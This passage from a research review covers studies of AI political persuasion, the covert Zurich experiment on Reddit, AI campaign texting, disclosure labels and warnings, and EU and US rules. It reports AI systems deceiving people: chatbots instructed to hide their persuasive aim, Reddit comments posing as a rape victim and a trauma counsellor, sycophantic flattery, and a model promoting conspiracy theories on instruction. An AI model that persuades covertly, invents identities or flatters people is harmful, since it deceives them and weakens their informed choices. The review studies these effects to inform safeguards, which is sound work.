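| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are changes from people's own first budgets. The differences from the neutral model were statistically significant for education in both groups, for veterans among the Democrats and for public safety among the Republicans. Here, 48 percent of participants asked for the model's opinion. People seem more willing to ask for advice when making a decision than when looking up a term.

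Fisher and colleagues created a strong slant by telling the model which side to take on each topic. Commercial models usually lean less obviously, and their ordinary leanings may have little effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. The confidence interval for the information-only result excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

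Writing with a slanted model may be more influential than reading its answers. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in which about 2,500 people used an AI assistant to write about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's position, and further than when they saw similar suggestions as fixed text. Warnings about the bias did not prevent this. People may partly persuade themselves by putting an argument into their own words, or may want their stated opinion to match what they just wrote.

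### The covert experiment on Reddit

People in all these studies had at least agreed to take part in research. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried hidden persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From late 2024 to early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. Some accounts also used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

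A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned a delta, the forum's marker for a comment that changed someone's mind, three to six times as often as human comments. Comments tailored to the poster did barely better than untailored ones, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the British experiments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented to it and that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without asking the university's ethics commission again. The researchers replied that telling users would have made a realistic test impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the knowledge was worth the small risk. The commission had advised them to inform users as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.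 The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

The moderators' objection is strongest for the invented identities. The forum exists for people to argue against each other's opinions, but a user who describes her own assault to someone who claims to have been through the same thing is relying on a lie. The researchers' defence also assumes the risk was small, and they had no way to ask the people exposed to it.

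The finding is hard to rely on. The draft never went through peer review, and its human baseline was low because it included the forum's many brief side remarks. A fairer comparison would have used human comments of similar length and care. The invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, also gave the model an advantage over honest people. A person who told the same lies might have earned more deltas too.

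The experiment still adds evidence that paid studies lack, because its users were spending their own time on topics they had chosen, and some publicly conceded a point to an AI they took for a person. But people post on ChangeMyView because they want to hear counterarguments, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention the way a political campaign usually does.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

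Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI agents to text voters. A campaign loads its speeches and press releases into the software, and the agent sends each voter an opening message that they can answer or ignore. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. These figures allow a rough estimate of the average effect:

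share who conversed = 35,000 / 3,000,000 ≈ 1.2 percent

average effect = 0.012 × 12.9 points ≈ 0.15 points

The 12.9-point figure is the AI's immediate effect in the contests with expert persuaders. Most of an immediate effect would be gone by election day if the conversation took place weeks or months earlier. The table shows the same calculation with two later measurements.

| Effect per conversation | Source of the figure | Average over everyone texted |
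|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points | Contests with expert persuaders, at once | 0.15 points |
| About 5 points | College tuition experiment, five weeks later | 0.06 points |
| 1.9 points | Contests with expert persuaders, after five to ten months | 0.02 points |

This calculation assumes that each text went to a different voter. If each voter received three texts, the firm reached 1 million people, 3.5 percent of them conversed, and the averages are three times as large. The calculation also assumes that a text conversation with an unpaid voter is as persuasive as a paid session with someone who has agreed to read and reply. The experiments measured opinions on policies, whereas campaigns want votes, which are probably harder to change.

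The people who reply differ from those who don't. Some already support the candidate, so there is little room to persuade them. Others may be more open to argument than the average voter. Vector says that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, much longer than the 14-minute median in the contests with expert persuaders. But people can enjoy a long conversation without changing their minds. The firm also says it trained its agent in deep canvassing, which did worst of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

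Another campaign had a similar response rate. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with the agent. All these figures come from the firm and the campaign, and the firm sells the service, so it has a commercial interest in presenting it well. Neither reported a comparison with voters who received no texts, which is needed to tell whether the conversations changed anything.

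The conversations can help a campaign even if they persuade nobody. Convos.ai's software scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer), and the campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again. Parsi's campaign received every transcript and planned to have human volunteers follow up by phone. In the petition experiments, people who already supported a cause were the easiest to move to action, so finding them may help a campaign more than arguing with opponents.

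An average of 0.15 points is also not very unusual in politics. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. At 5 points per conversation, 35,000 conversations would change the minds of about 1,750 people on a policy. That number is negligible nationally, but some local elections are decided by fewer votes.

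### What attention costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what it costs to get people's attention. They used the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who have already received the message, whereas a campaign has to pay for both steps.

The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. They assumed that each conversation had the lasting effect from their tuition experiment, about 5 percentage points, so changing one person's mind took 20 conversations and the cost per persuaded voter was about $74. That cost fell to $53 when the advertisement offered a dollar for taking part, and it was $48 on Prolific.

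Chatbots appear much cheaper than ordinary video ads, which were estimated to cost $100 per persuaded voter, but the comparison depends heavily on one assumption. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used 1 percent for the ads and 100 percent for the chatbots, which greatly favours the chatbots and which they describe as a limitation. At the median answer of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures.

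Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement that offered payment, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. This is close to Vector's response rate, although Vector used texts instead of paid ads. The researchers estimate that if the same share of 130 million American adults responded, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even reaching all of them would yield about 5,500 votes.

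### The argument from attention, and people who come by choice

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part of influence and that getting someone's attention is difficult. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. The response rates to the texts and the Meta advertisements support his argument. So does the contrast between Kalla's open conversation and hidden arguments, since only the open conversation guaranteed attention to the policy.

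In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for evidence in the midterm results. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of the at least $187 million spent on AI-generated ads, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of the money went on ads that can't reply to a voter, and polls miss for many reasons. An effect of 0.15 points among the people texted would also be too small to detect given a four-point polling error.

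Evidence on foreign influence campaigns fits Simon's argument better. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three networks of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from within their own circles. Posts are easy to produce, but they don't automatically find an audience. Experts told CNA that some operations may still be undiscovered and that their effects are hard to measure. These campaigns also relied mostly on posts and articles, so their failure is weak evidence of how chatbots influence people in conversation.

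The main reply to Simon is that chatbots already have an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six services in March 2025, and Shen and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million. These people choose to use chatbots and bring their own questions. A company that runs a chatbot, or anyone who secretly gained control of its instructions, could reach them without buying advertisements or sending texts.

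At that scale, even a very small effect on each user could affect a close election. If hidden arguments changed the answer of 1 person in 100, as in Kalla's estimate, a slanted chatbot with 100 million users would change about a million people's answers on that policy. By comparison, a nationwide advertising campaign on Meta was estimated to change 57,000 votes. The million figure assumes that nobody discovers the slant, and the true effect may be zero.

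People can also pay attention to a chatbot without paying attention to politics. Kalla's participants used theirs for eight weeks and their opinions barely changed, so a large audience doesn't by itself give the operator much influence over a particular opinion. The risk is probably greatest when people ask about a political choice they know little about, as in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. For example, a voter may ask a chatbot what a local ballot measure would do, read a slanted answer and vote the next morning, before the effect fades.

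## Disclosure, warnings and rules

A voter who gets a slanted answer about a ballot measure might discount it if she knew more about its source. A notice could tell her that an AI wrote the answer, that the AI is trying to persuade her, or what instructions its operator gave it. A tutorial could also teach her how chatbots persuade people and how to resist. Lawmakers have mostly required only a notice that an AI wrote the text, which has made almost no difference in experiments.

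### Telling people that an AI wrote the text

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

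Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Messages with the human label raised support by about one point more than those with the AI label, but this difference could be chance. The labels had no clear effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it.

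About 95 percent of readers who saw the AI label believed it. For many of them it was new information, since only 31 percent of people without a label assumed that an AI was the author. However, calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in conversation rather than on a fixed message, using a chatbot that argued for one of 60 British policies. One group saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label, and a preregistered test ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost 98 percent of the labelled group remembered the label afterwards, but it told them little new, because nearly everyone in the unlabelled group also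 knew they were talking to a chatbot.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

A third group in the same experiment saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points. After adjustment, the rise was 6.8 points smaller than with the label alone (4.4 to 9.3).

People who had read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they did not leave sooner. After the two compulsory rounds, they wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 compared with 3.0).

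The card revealed both the chatbot's aim and its instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Everyone, including the control group, had also learned that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign promoting the policy, which already gave them good reason to suspect that it was meant to persuade them. The card made this explicit, but it also revealed an order to hide the aim, which may have put people off by itself. If so, a campaign that was open about its aim would lose less from showing its instructions. Testing this would require one card that states only the aim and another that adds the order to hide it.

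### A general warning, with and without the aim

A warning can also work without any information about the particular chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that language models can sound confident, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which way the model would argue.

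| Experiment and warning | Effect of the warning on opinion change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | −1.8 points | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Political questions, general warning | −3.2 points | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| Political questions, general warning plus the model's aim | −3.5 points | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut opinion change by 48 percent (37 to 60 percent). Their estimate in points implies a smaller effect, since unwarned people moved 8.4 points on average and warnings reduced this by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two estimates probably differ because they weight the topics differently. About 4 to 6 points of change remained, depending on the estimate used.

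Adding the model's aim to the general warning made no significant difference. The aim could still matter on its own, since everyone who learned it had also read the general warning. Judging by the reported test, the comparison was also too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 3 points in either direction, roughly as large as the whole effect of the general warning.

### Why the aim may matter more than the author

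An AI label doesn't tell the reader how the writer chose its facts. Suppose a reader thinks a policy is as likely to be good as bad. Each relevant fact has a 60 percent chance of favouring the policy if it is good and a 40 percent chance if it is bad. If someone picks five facts at random and all of them favour the policy, her odds should rise by a factor of

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵ = 7.6

which takes her from 50 to 88 percent. Now suppose the source searched through a large collection of facts and kept only favourable ones. It could have found five whether the policy was good or bad, so they tell her almost nothing and she should stay near 50 percent. The same reasoning applies to a human source and a machine.

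This would explain why the AI label failed even with readers who had not realised an AI wrote the message. It would also explain why the general warning helped, since that warning mentioned selective information. Readers rarely know how hard the source had to search, so they should keep some confidence in the policy.

Psychologists offer another explanation, that people resist when they recognise an attempt to influence them. Someone who resents the pressure might reject even a strong fact that she can check, whereas someone correcting for selection would still accept it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found more counterarguing but no significant increase in anger, which fits the selection explanation somewhat better. However, they measured these reactions only after people had given their final opinions, so the reactions may not have caused the smaller shift.

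### Lessons in how chatbots persuade

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the reply that a scoring system rates highest. Some exercises involve persuasion, such as writing a message about losing weight that appeals to logic or credibility. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

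The 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that asked them to donate to charity, asked them for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels. Those who had done the tutorial had 42 percent lower odds of doing what the chatbot asked or recommended (p = 0.045). The confidence interval for this reduction runs from 4 to 65 percent, so the benefit could be very small.

People who had done the tutorial complied less in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, so it seems to have made them less receptive in general. Among those who paid, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot without a cause. This difference may not reflect better judgement, because the tutorial also affected which people paid.

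Research on misinformation has tested a related method called inoculation, which shows people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise it later. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, training against emotional manipulation helped people spot the tactic, but it helped them judge what was true only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles rather than conversations, where a misleading reply may come between two useful ones and the person has little time to think before responding.

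### Whether warnings also weaken accurate information

A warning that halves the effect of every chatbot would also halve the effect of those that correct mistakes. If 90 people get an accurate answer and 10 get a misleading one, and each answer shifts its reader's view by 10 points, the warning would prevent a total of 50 points of misleading change but also 450 points of useful change. A warning is therefore most valuable where misleading answers are common or especially harmful.

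The clearest evidence that warnings about political bias can make a model less persuasive comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest warning added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

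Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28 percent smaller drop (interval 16 to 40 percent). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

This warning appealed to party loyalty, so a neutral one might do less damage. In *Just the Facts*, for example, the AI was not clearly less effective when believers in conspiracy theories knew it would try to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their warning (−0.8 points on a 100-point scale, interval −2.4 to 0.7). But they did not test how people responded to accurate information after the warning, and someone can keep trusting AI in general while rejecting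 a correct answer.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust in the models by 0.45 standard deviations. People who knew more about AI became more confident in deciding when to rely on it. Those who knew less lost more trust and did not gain this confidence, so the messages may have left them unsure which answers to believe.

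Disclosing an operator's aim has an advantage over a general warning, because a notice that appears only when a chatbot has instructions to promote something would leave trust in other chatbots mostly intact. But this depends on the operator telling the truth, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

### Flattery and sponsored products

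Warnings have worked less well against sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as justified. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, and others saw one saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third banner added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

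The AI banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were in the right remains possible.

Participants felt just as understood and validated when they had seen a warning, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings. The warning also doesn't replace the flattery with criticism, which the comparison group had read in the earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A warning about persuasion achieves its aim if people ignore the persuader and keep their previous opinion, but someone who ignores a flatterer still hasn't heard the other person's side of the quarrel.

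A warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues either. Such a label identifies the promoted book but doesn't show how the chatbot has described the alternatives. A shopper also has no earlier choice to return to, unlike someone discussing a policy, who usually has at least a vague opinion.

### What people think of campaigns that use chatbots

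Disclosure may also make campaigns unpopular. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The campaign used either a person or a chatbot and aimed either to inform or to persuade. The table shows how these features changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

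| Judgement | Chatbot instead of a person, US / UK | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
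| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

All the differences are statistically significant except willingness in the chatbot column and Americans' willingness in the other column. The researchers had expected people to judge a persuasive chatbot especially harshly, but the combined penalty was no larger than the sum of the two separate penalties, and in Britain it was smaller.

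People can disapprove of a campaign without resisting its arguments. People objected to the chatbot but were as willing to talk with it as with a person. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because it made the conversation less awkward. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people can lose trust in a chatbot and remain just as open to its influence.

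The participants only imagined the outreach, and stated willingness is a poor predictor of how people respond to a real text. Only 1 or 2 percent of voters who got AI texts in the 2026 midterms had a conversation. Disapproval could restrain campaigns that worry about their reputation, but it also gives them a reason to hide what they are doing. In the other experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

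### European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. The requirement can stop a chatbot from passing as a human adviser or claiming the authority of lived experience, as with the invented trauma counsellor on Reddit. It does not limit how many claims a chatbot makes, which facts it leaves out or what aim its operator gives it. The label experiments suggest that the requirement will do little to weaken persuasion in ordinary chats.

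Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closer to regulating the influence itself. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An AI financial adviser with hidden instructions to push ruinous investments could fall under the ban. A chatbot that shifts opinion on a pension policy with accurate but one-sided facts probably does not. The ban is also hard to apply to small effects spread over millions of people, because it would be difficult to show that any one person had decided differently and been harmed as a result. It is unclear how far the ban covers unintended sycophancy.

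The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, these systems will be subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

A separate law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, is closer to the disclosure that worked in the experiment. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If the sponsor uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, recipients must also be told how it chose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but they suggest extending its approach to a chatbot's aims and instructions. This disclosure would reveal who is behind a message, but it wouldn't help with sycophancy, where there may be no sponsor.

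### American state laws

The United States had no federal policy on AI in political advertising as of May 2026, according to Deseret News (2026). Two federal labelling bills from 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. States have passed some laws of their own, mainly on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, recordings or videos. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) counts 29 states that regulate deepfakes in elections, while Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* cites a count of 31 by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

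Oregon requires candidates to disclose when they use AI to create campaign advertisements. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. A broader Texas bill on disclosure stalled in the state Senate, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Vermont requires a notice on deceptive synthetic media within 90 days of an election, according to State and Federal Communications (2026), a firm that tracks such rules. Courts struck down laws in California and Hawaii for violating the constitutional right to free speech.

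Most of these laws don't apply to persuasion by text. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explains that they typically cover only material showing a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and often only if someone intended it to cause harm. They address video's main advantage over text, which is making people believe that an event took place. They usually don't cover a chatbot that argues about housing policy for half an hour, because it doesn't depict anyone.

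CBS News reports that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. California is a partial exception. Since 2019, it has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. That law also addresses deception about who is speaking but doesn't restrict one-sided arguments.

Some campaign chatbots identify themselves more clearly than others. Ace Parsi's campaign says it tells voters at the start that they are texting with a chatbot. In a demonstration by Convos.ai, the bot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could easily describe a person. When a reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker, it called itself a digital assistant. Its first message made clear which side it was on, so a notice about its aim might add little. But a voter would still not know that the software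 was scoring her support for the candidate or that the campaign could read the whole conversation.

### Developers' own policies

Developers can restrict persuasion through usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying, or to manipulate or deceive people. Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a ban on uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target individual voters.

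Under these policies, a developer can act against a hidden aim that no voter would notice, because it may be able to see the operator's instructions. The policies are hard to enforce, since an instruction to argue for a public policy looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign or a debating club. They also don't bind anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computers. And a written policy doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. Ordinary GPT-4o, for example, nearly always promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

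Developers' safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities they will test for, differ in how they treat persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked it as a separate risk. The April 2025 version dropped that category and left the risk to usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

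Such a threshold can catch a very persuasive new model before its release. It is less suited to a model of ordinary persuasiveness that flatters millions of users, because that harm comes from repetition and scale. Developers would have to address it by reducing sycophancy in training. They could also require accuracy in the system prompt, which made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Another option is to limit the speed and length of replies, which removed the AI's advantage over expert debaters. But longer and faster replies also make a chatbot more useful, so a developer would probably accept such a limit only for uses such as political campaigning.
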